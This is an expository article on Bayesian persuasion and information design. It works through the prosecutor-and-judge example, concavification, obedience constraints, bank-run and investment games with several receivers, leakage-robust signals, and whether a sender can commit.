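# Bayesian persuasion and information design: why the model is hard to apply and what practical restrictions have been proposed

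## The sender-receiver model and what it assumes

Bayesian persuasion is a model in economic theory of how a sender can influence a receiver's decision purely by choosing what information she sees before she acts. He pays her nothing and cannot threaten her. She knows what he wants and how he arranged the information, and she draws correct conclusions from whatever she sees. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave the model its present form and asked whether such a sender can still gain, which he often can. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), a review of the work that followed, gives some everyday examples. A school may improve its students' job prospects by issuing only coarse grades, and Google may reduce congestion by giving drivers noisy information about traffic. When several receivers play a game with one another, many economists use the term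 information design instead, though some use the two names interchangeably.

### States, beliefs and the order of moves

The receiver must make a decision without knowing a relevant fact, which theorists call the state. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a judge must convict or acquit a defendant, and the state is whether the defendant is guilty. Before any investigation, the judge and the prosecutor both put the probability of guilt at 0.3, which is called the prior. The judge's probability after seeing evidence is called the posterior.

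Bayes' rule gives the step from one to the other. Imagine 1,000 defendants like this one, of whom 300 are guilty, and a forensic test that comes out positive for 240 of the guilty and for 70 of the innocent. There are 310 positive results and 240 of them belong to guilty people, so a judge who sees a positive result should put the probability of guilt at 240/310, or about 0.77. In general:

posterior of a state = (prior of that state × probability of the message in that state) ÷ (overall probability of the message)

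In this model, a signal is the rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. For the forensic test, the rule is that the result is positive with probability 0.8 if the defendant is guilty and 0.1 if the defendant is innocent. A message is a single output of the rule, such as a positive result. In a courtroom, the prosecutor's choice of signal includes whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness.

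Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, set out the timing step by step. For one receiver with no information of her own it comes to this:

1. The sender picks a signal and binds himself to it.
2. Chance settles the state.
3. The signal produces a message. The receiver, who knows the signal, sees the message.
4. She updates her belief and acts.
5. Both collect their payoffs, which depend on her action and the state.

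The sender chooses how the evidence will be produced before any exists, and has no choices left once it does. Most of the theory follows from this order. The sender never needs to know the state. As Bergemann and Morris point out, a prosecutor can set up an investigation whose results depend on whether the defendant is guilty, even though he may never learn the answer himself, much as a doctor orders a test without knowing what the patient has.

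### The prosecutor and the judge

The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just decision (convicting the guilty or acquitting the innocent) and 0 for an unjust one. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. If the judge believes the defendant is guilty with probability μ, her expected payoff is μ from convicting and 1 − μ from acquitting. She therefore convicts when μ is at least 0.5, her action threshold.

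If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty stays at 0.3 and she always acquits. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, which is called full disclosure, she convicts exactly the guilty, or 30 percent of defendants. An honest prosecutor facing a rational judge can get more convictions than this by choosing an investigation that only partly reveals the truth.

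But suppose the investigation reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for a share q of the innocent ones. After a "guilty" report, the judge's posterior is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7q), which is at least 0.5 as long as q is no larger than 3/7. The prosecutor wants q as high as possible, so he chooses 3/7. Of the 1,000 defendants, 300 guilty and 300 innocent now receive a "guilty" report, and the judge convicts all 600.

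| Signal | Judge's posterior | Conviction rate | Innocent defendants convicted | Judge's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.3 | 0 | none | 0.7 |
| Full disclosure | 0 or 1 | 0.3 | none | 1 |
| Prosecutor's optimum | 0 or 0.5 | 0.6 | 3 in 7 | 0.7 |

The judge knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions, yet she convicts 60 percent of all defendants. She is not deceived, because she knows that a "guilty" report is right only half the time. Any informative investigation must sometimes raise her belief in guilt and sometimes lower it. The prosecutor gains because the judge convicts when her belief rises to 0.5, while a fall does not hurt the prosecutor because she would have acquitted without the investigation.

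The last column of the table shows that the judge does no better under the prosecutor's optimum than with no investigation, so the prosecutor keeps the whole benefit of the evidence. The evidence cannot make her worse off, because a rational receiver can always ignore what she sees. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if real-world persuasion systematically harms the people it targets, those people are probably not the fully rational receivers of the model.

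### Bayes plausibility

Under the optimal signal, the judge's posterior is 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6. The average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which equals the prior. Under every signal, the posteriors weighted by their probabilities average to the prior, a property Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility. It holds because an investigation sorts the 1,000 defendants into piles, one for each message, and the judge's posterior for a pile is the share of guilty people in it. However the prosecutor arranges the piles, they contain 300 guilty people in total.

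More surprising is the converse. Pick any set of posteriors and any probabilities for them, and as long as they average to the prior, some signal produces them. The recipe is Bayes' rule run backwards:

probability of a message in a state = (posterior of that state after the message × overall probability of the message) ÷ (prior of that state)

At the prosecutor's optimum, the "guilty" message has overall probability 0.6 and leads to a posterior of 0.5. The recipe therefore sends this message with probability 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 1 for guilty defendants and 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 3/7 for innocent ones, which is the signal found above. Bayesian updating requires only that the receiver's posteriors average to the prior. This simplifies the sender's problem, because he can choose how to split the prior into posteriors without considering particular tests or witnesses.

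In the prosecutor's problem, 30% of defendants are guilty, and he can win convictions only for groups in which at least half the defendants are guilty. Those groups can therefore contain at most 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60% of all defendants.

### Finding the optimum by concavification

A graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief in guilt gives the same answer, and the method also works for other payoffs. The payoff is 0 for every belief below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. If the prosecutor splits the prior into two posteriors, his average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the two corresponding points on the graph. The highest average payoff he can get from any split is the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the graph. (A concave curve never bends upwards.) Finding his best payoff by drawing this curve is called concavification.

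For the prosecutor, the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.5, and is flat after that. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. No signal can give him a higher average payoff, because his payoff at every belief μ is at most 2μ. His average payoff is therefore at most twice the average posterior, which Bayes plausibility fixes at 0.3.

A sender gains from persuasion exactly when the concave curve lies above his payoff graph at the prior. If the graph is itself concave, he should stay silent, and if it is convex (bending upwards throughout), he should disclose everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply this to a lobbyist who can commission a study for a well-meaning politician. The politician sets policy at her best estimate of the social optimum. The lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted average of the social optimum, with weight α, and a fixed extreme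 position. When α is above one half, his payoff is convex in her beliefs and he pays for a fully revealing study. When α is below one half, it is concave and he commissions nothing. Both results hold however extreme the fixed position is. The lobbyist never wants a slanted study, which conflicts with the impression that industry-funded research tends to favour industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that in such cases the audience may not be fully rational, the lobbyist may be unable to commit to leaving the results unaltered, or the payoffs may differ from those in the example.

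In most problems, the graph of the sender's expected payoff against the receiver's belief is neither concave nor convex. For these problems, "Bayesian Persuasion" (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves that the sender gains from persuasion at almost every prior if the receiver has finitely many actions and there is some belief the sender would want to share with her if he held it. The graph is practical only with two or three states, because beliefs over more states have too many dimensions to draw.

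The geometry is decades older than the persuasion model. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed it in reports written between 1966 and 1968, in part with Richard Stearns, at the initiative of the US Disarmament Agency. They studied two players who repeat the same game forever, where only one of them knows which game it is. Whenever the informed player uses his information, his moves reveal it. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, explains that early moves in an endless game don't directly affect payoffs, so they can serve as messages, and the opponent's posteriors obey the averaging condition above, which game theorists call the splitting lemma. The informed player can then guarantee himself the concavified payoff. Forges also stresses how the two models differ. Aumann and Maschler's informed player knows the state and cannot commit to a rule, and the difficult part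 of their result is that he can guarantee no more than the concavified payoff, which is false when the game ends after finitely many rounds. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) credits Aumann and Maschler with the technique and Kamenica and Gentzkow with the formulation that has a committed sender.

### Messages as recommendations

A signal could use any number of messages. For example, an investigation might produce a forty-page report or a score out of a hundred. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender can do just as well with at most one message for each action, so each message amounts to a recommendation that the receiver follows.

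For any signal, we can replace all the messages that lead the judge to convict with the single message "convict", and all those that lead her to acquit with "acquit". She preferred conviction after each of the original messages in the first group, so she still prefers it when she knows only that one of them occurred. The same reasoning applies to acquittal. In each state she therefore convicts exactly as often as before, and nobody's payoff changes.

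This turns the prosecutor's problem into a choice of two numbers: the probability x of recommending conviction when the defendant is guilty, and the probability y of recommending it when the defendant is innocent. The judge follows a recommendation to convict if 0.3x is at least 0.7y, a type of constraint that Bergemann and Morris call obedience. The prosecutor maximises 0.3x + 0.7y subject to this constraint. He sets x = 1, and the constraint then limits y to 3/7. Because the objective and the constraint are both linear, this is a linear program, for which good algorithms exist. Unlike concavification, this approach extends readily to several receivers.

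Bergemann and Morris list the conditions for reducing signals to action recommendations: every signal is available, using information has no cost, there is only one designer, and the setting is static. If some signals are illegal or cannot be produced in a laboratory, the signal that only recommends an action may be one of them.

### Indifference and ties

At the prosecutor's optimum, a judge who sees a "guilty" report is exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting. If she strictly preferred to convict, he could have reported a few more innocent defendants as guilty and still won convictions. When she acquits, she is certain the defendant is innocent, because the prosecutor would have won more convictions by reporting every guilty defendant as guilty. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, except for some knife-edge preferences, the receiver is indifferent between two actions whenever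 the sender gains from persuasion and an optimal signal leaves her believing that every state is possible. The optimum is therefore sensitive to small errors about what the receiver wants.

A judge whose posterior is exactly 0.5 has no reason to prefer either verdict, so the model needs an assumption about what she does. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume she chooses the verdict the sender prefers. If she acquitted instead, the signal with q = 3/7 would win no convictions, and the prosecutor would have to choose a slightly lower q. With q = 0.42, for example, her posterior after a guilty signal is about 0.505 and she convicts 59.4 percent of the time. He could always do better by moving q closer to 3/7, so no best signal would exist, but he could get his payoff as close to 0.6 as he liked.

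With a single receiver, the assumption that the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour matters little. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, cite a more general result by Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, which shows that with finitely many states and actions, and for almost all preferences, the sender earns the same payoff in every equilibrium of the persuasion game, however the receiver breaks ties. With several receivers, the assumption that they settle on the sender's favourite equilibrium matters much more.

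### Cheap talk and verifiable disclosure

Economists had studied strategic communication long before 2011, mostly with senders who already know the state when they decide what to say. In cheap talk, the model of Crawford and Sobel (1982), the sender can send any message, true or false, without directly affecting his own payoff. In models of verifiable disclosure, which go back to Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, he can withhold facts but cannot lie. Frechette (2017) sorts these two models and Bayesian persuasion by whether the receiver can verify messages and whether the sender can commit. Cheap talk has neither feature, disclosure has only verification, and Bayesian persuasion has only commitment.

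The judge convicts 60 percent of the time when the prosecutor can commit, 30 percent under verifiable disclosure, and never under cheap talk. Under cheap talk, if some message led her to convict, the prosecutor would send it whether or not the defendant was guilty. The message would then carry no information, and her belief would stay at 0.3, which is too low to convict. Under verifiable disclosure, the prosecutor presents proof of guilt whenever he has it, so the judge infers from silence that the defendant is innocent and convicts only when she sees proof.

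The gap between cheap talk and commitment can be smaller. Lipnowski and Ravid showed that when the sender's payoff does not depend on the state, his best cheap-talk payoff also comes from a curve drawn over his payoff graph. This curve, the quasiconcave envelope, fills in only the dips, where the graph falls and later rises again. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) describes the value of commitment as the difference between this envelope and the concave one. The prosecutor's payoff graph is a step with no dips, so cheap talk gives him nothing and commitment is worth the full 0.6. Forges works through an example, due to Salamanca, in which the receiver has four actions and the sender's payoff graph does have a dip. The sender gets 0 from silence, 2 from cheap talk, 2.5 from speaking through a neutral mediator who cannot check his claims, and 2.8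 with commitment.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the sender a higher payoff than persuasion with commitment. The commitment payoff is therefore an upper bound, 0.6 in the prosecutor example, and it is useful even where commitment is doubtful because one can measure how far any weaker arrangement falls short of it. Kamenica and Lin connect the value of commitment to the fine balance described above. With finitely many states and actions, and again for almost all preferences, commitment raises the sender's payoff exactly when every optimal signal leaves the receiver indifferent between actions after some message.

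### The assumptions behind the number

To reach a conviction rate of 0.6, the prosecutor needs all of the following.

- He is bound to the signal. When the investigation yields "innocent", he reports "innocent", though he would gain by saying otherwise.
- He knows what the judge believes. She starts from 0.3, as he does, and she has no evidence of her own.
- He knows what she wants, and so knows that her threshold is 0.5.
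- She updates by Bayes' rule and then takes the action with the highest expected payoff.
- He can choose any signal at all, including one that never errs on the guilty and errs on exactly 3/7 of the innocent.
- He can work out which signal is best. With two states this takes a line of algebra, but with many states or many receivers it may not be feasible.

Specialists consider some of these assumptions more troublesome than others. In *Bayesian persuasion and information design*, an editorial for a journal issue on the subject, Kamenica, Kim and Zapechelnyuk (2021) single out two, fully rational Bayesian receivers and unconstrained signals, and argue that relaxing them would make the theory much more widely applicable. Their view carries some weight because one of them co-invented the model. On the first assumption, they find it implausible that individual voters or consumers would share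 a common prior and process new information as the model requires, and they call for laboratory and field tests as well as alternative theories.

On the second, they observe that a prosecutor may have several forensic tests available but be unable to design a new one, and that a data analyst may be able to cherry-pick a sample without controlling how the data arise. They also note that an inspector may be unable to tell whether a sender randomised a message or picked the one he liked. The editorial treats this as a constraint on signals, but it is just as much a problem of commitment, which the editorial discusses separately and more briefly.

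Kamenica and Gentzkow anticipated part of the complaint about signals. If no available test reveals guilt for certain, they suggest, one can redefine the state as the result of the most informative test available, and the sender then chooses only how much to blur that result. The model therefore doesn't need perfect tests, but to reach the optimum the prosecutor must still be able to blur the result in the right proportion. Kamenica and Lin consider a prosecutor who has full commitment but cannot legally randomise, so he must give every innocent defendant the same report. His best signal is then full disclosure, and his conviction rate falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

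## Several receivers and the choice among equilibria

A depositor deciding whether to withdraw her savings cares about her bank's health and about what the other depositors will do. A sender with several such receivers, usually called the designer, must therefore consider what each expects the others to do. In *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, Bergemann and Morris (2016) describe a designer who chooses what the players learn but takes the game as given, including the players, their possible actions, and the payoffs from each combination of actions. An auction designer instead sets the rules and takes the bidders' information as given.

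### Obedience with many players

As with one receiver, the designer can restrict himself to recommending an action to each player. Let σ(a | θ) be the probability that he recommends the combination of actions a when the state is θ, let ψ(θ) be the prior, and let uᵢ(a, θ) be player i's payoff. His rule σ is obedient if the following holds for every player i, every action aᵢ he might recommend to her, and every alternative bᵢ:

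Σ ψ(θ) × σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | θ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0

The sum runs over all states θ and all recommendations a₋ᵢ to the other players. The square bracket is what player i gains by following her recommendation rather than switching to bᵢ, if everyone else follows theirs. Her decision depends on her posterior probabilities, but using them as weights would only divide every term by the overall probability of her recommendation, which doesn't change the sign of the sum. If players have private information, there is a separate inequality for each thing a player might know.

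Bergemann and Morris call any obedient rule a Bayes correlated equilibrium. The set of these rules contains every outcome that some signal and some equilibrium of the game could produce. With only one possible state, a Bayes correlated equilibrium is the correlated equilibrium that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. The obedience inequalities and the designer's expected payoff are both linear in σ, so the designer's problem is a linear programme. The programme can be very large, because twenty players with two actions each have more than a million combinations of actions in every state.

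The set is useful even when there is no designer. In their later survey, Bergemann and Morris point out that an economist who does not know what market participants know can use it to find the full range of possible outcomes. For example, she can find the largest possible swings in an economy's output by imagining a designer who wants to maximise them.

### A regulator and his depositors

In Bergemann and Morris's main example, a bank is solvent or insolvent with equal probability. A depositor who stays gets y if the bank is solvent and −1 if it is insolvent, and one who runs gets 0. The regulator wants as few runs as possible. Let y be 0.9, the value they use in their diagrams, and let ρ_S and ρ_I be the probabilities that the depositor runs on a solvent and on an insolvent bank. She obeys a recommendation to stay if

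0.5 × (1 − ρ_S) × 0.9 − 0.5 × (1 − ρ_I) ≥ 0, or ρ_I ≥ 0.1 + 0.9ρ_S

The regulator does best with ρ_S = 0 and ρ_I = 0.1. Of 1,000 banks, 500 are solvent and 500 insolvent, and he recommends staying with all the solvent ones and 450 of the insolvent ones. Depositors run on the other 50. They would run on all 1,000 if he told them nothing, and on the 500 insolvent ones if he disclosed everything. This is the prosecutor's problem with different numbers. Here a depositor stays if the probability that her bank is solvent is at least 1/1.9, or about 0.53. If she also had a private tip that was right 70 percent of the time, the regulator would be more limited. The lowest possible ρ_I would rise from 0.1 to 0.43, even if he knew what the tip was.

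Suppose there are two depositors, and each gets an extra ε if both stay. If ε is positive, each has more reason to stay when the other stays, as in an ordinary bank run, and their actions are called strategic complements. If ε is negative, their actions are strategic substitutes, which is more typical of firms competing in the same market. The survey uses the same game, but with firms that invest instead of depositors who stay. Lowering y to 0.4 makes the effect of ε easier to see.

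Both depositors always stay with a solvent bank. Let p be the probability that each of them stays with an insolvent one, and r the probability that both do. Obedience then requires

p ≤ 0.4 + ε × (1 + r)

The regulator wants p to be high. If ε is positive, a larger r relaxes the constraint, and r is largest when both depositors always get the same recommendation, so he should make a public announcement. If ε is negative, he wants r as small as possible, so he sends private messages and never advises both depositors to stay with an insolvent bank.

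| Effect of both staying | p with public messages | p with private messages that never coincide at an insolvent bank |
|---|---|---|
| Each gains 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Each loses 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The general formulas are (y + ε)/(1 − ε) for the public announcement and y + ε for the private messages. The second formula is correct when y + ε is at most one half. Bergemann and Morris state it for values of y above one half, where it would need a negative probability that both depositors run.

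In this example the regulator coordinates the depositors only because it makes obedience easier to achieve, but he might also care directly about whether they act alike. Suppose y is 0.9 again, ε is close to zero, and he needs only one depositor to stay. When the bank is insolvent, he can pick one of the two at random and privately advise her to stay. A depositor who gets this advice thinks the bank is solvent with probability 2/3, well above her threshold, so at least one depositor always stays. A public announcement could keep depositors at an insolvent bank only about 90 percent of the time.

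Even a benevolent designer may hide information when there are several receivers. With one receiver whose interests he shares, he would tell her everything. But players in a game often fail to act in their joint interest. For instance, two firms may invest too little because each ignores how its investment helps the other. Vague information can then lead them to invest more than they would if they knew the state.

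### Following the recommendations is only one equilibrium

Under the public announcement in the first row of the table, each depositor who hears "stay" thinks the bank is solvent with probability 0.64. If she expects the other to stay, staying is worth 0 to her on average, the same as running. If she expects the other to run, staying is worth −0.1, so she runs too. Both depositors running after hearing "stay" is therefore also an equilibrium. If the regulator makes the announcement slightly more reliable, staying together becomes strictly better than running, but both running remains an equilibrium.

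Obedience means only that each player is willing to follow her recommendation if she expects the others to follow theirs. The linear programme therefore gives the payoff of a designer who can choose the equilibrium as well as the signal. With one receiver, this amounts to assuming that she breaks ties in the designer's favour. With several, the argument for using only recommendations also fails if the designer cannot choose the equilibrium. If a single message, "stay", replaces every message that leads a player to stay, the original equilibrium survives, but new ones may appear because the discarded detail may have ruled them out.

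The designer can lose nearly everything if the receivers play the equilibrium that is worst for him. In an example from Bergemann and Morris's survey, two firms each earn x if both invest. A firm that invests alone loses 1, except that the first firm still earns x in the good state. Only the first firm knows the state. Suppose x is 0.5 and the good state has a probability of only 1 percent. A designer who can choose the equilibrium doesn't need to send a signal, because it is already an equilibrium for both firms to always invest. If he has to count on the worst equilibrium, no signal gets them to invest more than 0.01/(1 − x) of the time, which is 2 percent.

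### Designing for the worst equilibrium

Under adversarial equilibrium selection, players are assumed to settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the designer. *On Information Design in Games* (Mathevet, Perego and Taneva, 2020) extends concavification to games by tracking what players believe about each other's beliefs as well as about the state. It uses the method to find the best signal for an investment game with adversarial selection. *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2020) solves the designer's problem under adversarial selection for a broad class of games in which each player chooses between a low and a high action, and the high action becomes more attractive as more of the other players take it.

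Their leading example has two investors and two equally likely states. Not investing pays 0, and investing pays the following.

| | Bad state, alone | Bad state, together | Good state, alone | Good state, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor 1 | −7 | −4 | 2 | 5 |
| Investor 2 | −8 | −5 | 1 | 4 |

The designer wants as many investors as possible to invest. If he can choose the equilibrium, he always tells investor 1 to invest, and he tells investor 2 to invest in the good state and in four fifths of bad states. Investor 2 is then just willing to obey, since 4 − 0.8 × 5 = 0, and the expected number of investors is 1.9. But if investor 1 expects investor 2 to stay out, her expected payoff from investing is (2 − 7)/2 = −2.5. Investor 2 would also lose by investing alone, so there is another equilibrium in which neither ever invests.

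The designer could rule it out with a public announcement reliable enough to make investor 1 invest on her own. She would have to believe that the probability of the good state is above 7/9, and investor 2 would then follow. The designer can make such an announcement in the good state and in nearly 2/7 of bad states, so the expected number of investors who invest is 1.29.

Private messages can bring this close to 1.5. Suppose the designer wants both to invest in the good state and in just under half of bad states. When he wants investment, the state is then good with probability 2/3, and the average payoffs are −1 alone and 2 together for investor 1, and −2 alone and 1 together for investor 2. Announcing this publicly would leave both equilibria in place. Instead he sends each investor a number:

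1. He puts the investors in a random order, with investor 1 first two thirds of the time.
2. He draws a starting number from a very wide range. The first investor gets this number and the second gets the next one up.
3. On rare occasions in the good state, he gives both investors the number 1. These occasions are still much more common than getting a 1 from the ordinary draw.
4. When he does not want investment, he tells both of them so.

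An investor who gets a 1 is almost certain that the state is good, so she invests whatever the other does. An investor who gets a 2 knows that the other has either a 1 or a 3. An investor with a 1 will invest, and at worst an investor with a 3 will not. In this worst case, her expected payoff is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0 if she is investor 1, and 1/3 × (−2) + 2/3 × 1 = 0 if she is investor 2. Because the designer includes slightly less than half of the bad states, both payoffs are actually slightly above zero, and she invests. The same reasoning then applies to an investor who gets a 3, and to each higher number in turn. In the only equilibrium, therefore, everyone who gets a number invests.

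Morris and colleagues call the condition behind this construction sequential obedience. There must be a random ordering of the players such that each player, without knowing her place in it, strictly prefers the high action even if she expects only the players ahead of her to take it. They prove that this condition and ordinary obedience are together necessary and essentially sufficient for an outcome to occur even in the worst equilibrium, as long as in some state everyone would take the high action regardless of what the others do. The conditions are a finite list of linear inequalities, so the designer still solves a linear programme.

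In the example, the designer can also find the answer without the programme. If nobody invests at first and the investors switch one at a time, their gains add up to 6 in the good state (2 + 4 or 1 + 5) and −12 in the bad state (−7 − 5 or −8 − 4), whoever switches first. Morris and colleagues prove that when the order never matters, and neither the players' payoffs nor the designer's interest in them is too unequal, it is optimal to have either everyone or no one take the high action, which here is investing. The designer can then treat the players as a single receiver who gets 6 from investing in the good state and −12 in the bad state. She invests if she thinks the probability of the good state is at least 2/3, so from a prior of 0.5 he can get her to invest with probability 0.5 ÷ (2/3) = 0.75. With two investors, his expected payoff is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5.

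| Expected number of investors | Public messages only | Private messages allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's best equilibrium | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Designer's worst equilibrium | 1.29 | 1.5 |

Assuming that the investors will play the worst equilibrium thus lowers the designer's payoff by about a fifth here and changes the kind of signal he wants. The best signal for the favourable equilibrium treats the investors differently and sometimes has one invest alone, whereas under the worst equilibrium he wants them to invest together or not at all.

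No real regulator would send depositors numbers from an endless list, but Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2022) show that a much simpler signal achieves the optimum for large populations of identical players. The signal, which is known from the theory of global games, gives each player a slightly noisy private reading of the state. A designer who can release information over time may lose nothing from there being several equilibria. In *Informational Puts*, Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui (2024) study coordination games with two actions. The designer stays silent while players choose the action he prefers, but releases partial public information if they start to abandon it. They prove that this policy makes his best equilibrium the only one.

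### When private messages leak

The private schemes above fail if the players compare messages. If two depositors find that the regulator told one to stay and the other to run, they know that the bank is insolvent. The two investors would learn less about the state from comparing their numbers, and would still think it is good with probability about 2/3. But each would now know exactly what the other knows, and the equilibrium without investment would return.

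Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang (2024), in *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion*, measure how much payoff a sender loses by guarding against leaks. In their example, a seller sends private advertisements to three buyers for a product that is either good or bad. A buyer follows the message "buy" if the probability of receiving it when the product is bad is at most θ times the probability when it is good. θ is 1 for the first buyer, 0.5 for the second and 0.001 for the third, who is very sceptical. If nothing leaks, the seller should recommend a good product to everyone. He should recommend a bad one to the first buyer alone with probability 0.5, to the first two with probability 0.499, and to all three with probability 0.001. His average payoff from a bad product, sales minus production costs, is then about 0.9.

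The third buyer sees "don't buy" only if the product is bad. If she posts her message online, the other two stop buying, and the seller's payoff from a bad product falls to 0.002. More generally, Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a single leak is enough to break the optimal private signal whenever receivers differ in how easily the sender can persuade them.

To repair it, the seller must sometimes send "don't buy" for a good product too, which he can do by tossing a separate coin for each buyer. For a bad product, he keeps the same combinations of "buy" messages but sends each a quarter as often, and otherwise sends everyone "don't buy". Every buyer now follows "buy" even after seeing one other buyer's message, and the seller earns about 0.22 from a bad product. However, the coin tosses also lose him sales of good products. If those sales matter more to him, he can use full disclosure instead,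 which leaks don't affect because every buyer already knows whether the product is good.

The general results concern the ratio of the sender's best payoff without leaks to his best payoff when every receiver may see up to k messages meant for others and must still follow a recommendation to act. If each additional buyer is worth more to the sender the more others buy, this ratio can grow like 2ᵏ until it reaches the number of receivers. With 1,000 receivers, guarding against about ten leaks can therefore reduce the sender's payoff about as much as making every message public. If each additional buyer is worth less the more others buy, the ratio grows only in proportion to k.

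Random leaks are less damaging. When k randomly chosen receivers reveal their messages to one other receiver, the sender loses at most a constant factor, however large k is. When the k receivers broadcast their messages to everyone, the loss grows at most in proportion to k. Here the sender can make a dangerous message uninformative. The seller, for example, can always tell the third buyer not to buy. He gives up 0.002, but the third buyer's message no longer reveals anything. If one randomly chosen buyer then broadcasts her message, the seller keeps about two thirds of his original payoff from a bad product.

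These bounds apply to two states and to receivers who do not care what the others do. They do not cover depositors or investors, for whom a leak also changes what each expects the others to do. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (Kitano and Yanagita, 2026) studies the related problem of a single receiver who may learn more than the sender intended.

### Drivers with different beliefs

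Obedience can also fail even when players keep their messages private, if some of them start from a different prior than the designer's. In *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games*, Hu and Ferguson (2026) study a traffic planner who sees the state of the roads and privately recommends routes to many drivers. The more drivers take a road, the slower it becomes. The planner wants to minimise total travel time and designs his recommendations around one prior, but each driver may hold any belief within a distance ε of it. They call his rule robustly obedient if no driver with such a belief would gain by switching roads.

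For small ε and Euclidean distance between beliefs, this means obedience with a safety margin. The sum in the obedience inequality must be at least ε times a measure of how much the gain from obeying varies between states. The margin is zero for advice that is equally good in every state and large for advice that is very good in one state and bad in another.

A robustly obedient rule exists for every ε if the planner can recommend, in each state, the traffic pattern that drivers who knew the state would settle into. No driver can gain by departing from that pattern in any state, so it does not matter how likely she thinks each state is. But recommending these patterns gives up the benefit of hiding information, and the planner may not be able to use all of them, for instance if he has to keep traffic off a certain road.

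Hu and Ferguson show that the planner may then have no room for error. Suppose he can only recommend that everyone take road 1. In the first state, road 1 takes no time and road 2 takes 2 units. In the second state, road 1 takes 2 units and road 2 takes 1. A driver who gives the first state probability μ expects to lose 2μ − (1 − μ) = 3μ − 1 by switching to road 2. If the planner's prior is μ = 1/3, a driver who shares it is indifferent, like the judge at the prosecutor's optimum, and obeys. But any driver who thinks the first state even slightly less likely takes road 2.

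A larger ε rules out more of the planner's options, so the lowest travel time he can achieve may rise but can't fall. Hu and Ferguson generated 100 random networks with five roads and five states, and allowed the planner six traffic patterns. Among the networks that had an obedient rule to begin with, the extra travel time rose with ε and varied more across networks, and in some networks the planner eventually had no robustly obedient rule. Drivers in such a network might still obey him, because robust obedience requires obedience under every belief within the chosen distance, and the actual drivers may hold only some of those beliefs.

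## Whether the sender can be bound to the announced signal

Under the prosecutor's best signal, 400 of every 1,000 investigations end in a report of "innocent". In each of those cases he would rather report "guilty", because a judge who trusted him would convict. If nothing bound him to the announced signal, the judge would stop trusting him and acquit everyone.

### What commitment consists of

The model assumes that the sender chooses the signal before he knows the state, that the receiver sees which signal he has chosen, and that the sender reports the message truthfully. These assumptions can fail separately, and some failures do much more harm than others.

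Suppose the prosecutor already knows whether the defendant is guilty when he orders the test, but the judge still sees the test and its result. If he ordered one test for the guilty and another for the innocent, his choice would reveal the answer. He can instead order the usual test every time. If the judge treats any other test as a sign of innocence unless its result proves guilt, the prosecutor has no reason to switch. Under the usual test, the judge convicts every guilty defendant and convicts an innocent one with probability 3/7, whereas she would never convict a defendant she knew was innocent. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, summarise the general condition from research on informed senders: in every state, the sender must get at least what he would get by revealing that state. The prosecutor meets this condition, so he need not lose anything by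 knowing the answer in advance.

Hiding the choice of test is far more damaging. If the judge saw the result but not the test, the prosecutor would order a test that comes out positive for every defendant, so the judge would ignore positive results and acquit. The same happens if the prosecutor can misreport results, since his reports are then cheap talk. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) also separates the duty to disclose every result from the inability to fabricate one. The distinction matters in practice because a company that would never invent a clinical trial may still choose not to publish one.

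### The case for assuming commitment

Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that their assumption is strong, and they describe five kinds of situation in which they consider it a reasonable approximation.

The first is a legal duty to disclose. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor violates due process by failing to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. He will volunteer evidence against the accused anyway, so the law and his own interest together should lead him to disclose everything. But the ruling concerns evidence that exists and does not commit him to an investigation plan. A further difficulty, Kamenica and Gentzkow note, is that he must also report any unexpected witness who comes forward, even if he designed the investigation to leave open the question she answers.

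A school or rating agency may not be able to avoid learning everything, but it can publish a rule for how much it passes on, such as a coarse grading scale. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, object that outsiders often cannot check whether the school follows its rule, because they can usually see only how many students got each grade.

Contracts and reputation can also bind a sender. Firms commit to the information they will seek for performance reviews, and academic departments follow fixed rules for tenure reviews. But a breach is hard to recognise. Even when the prosecutor follows his rule, he reports 300 innocent people as "guilty" in every 1,000 cases, so a single wrong report does not prove that he cheated.

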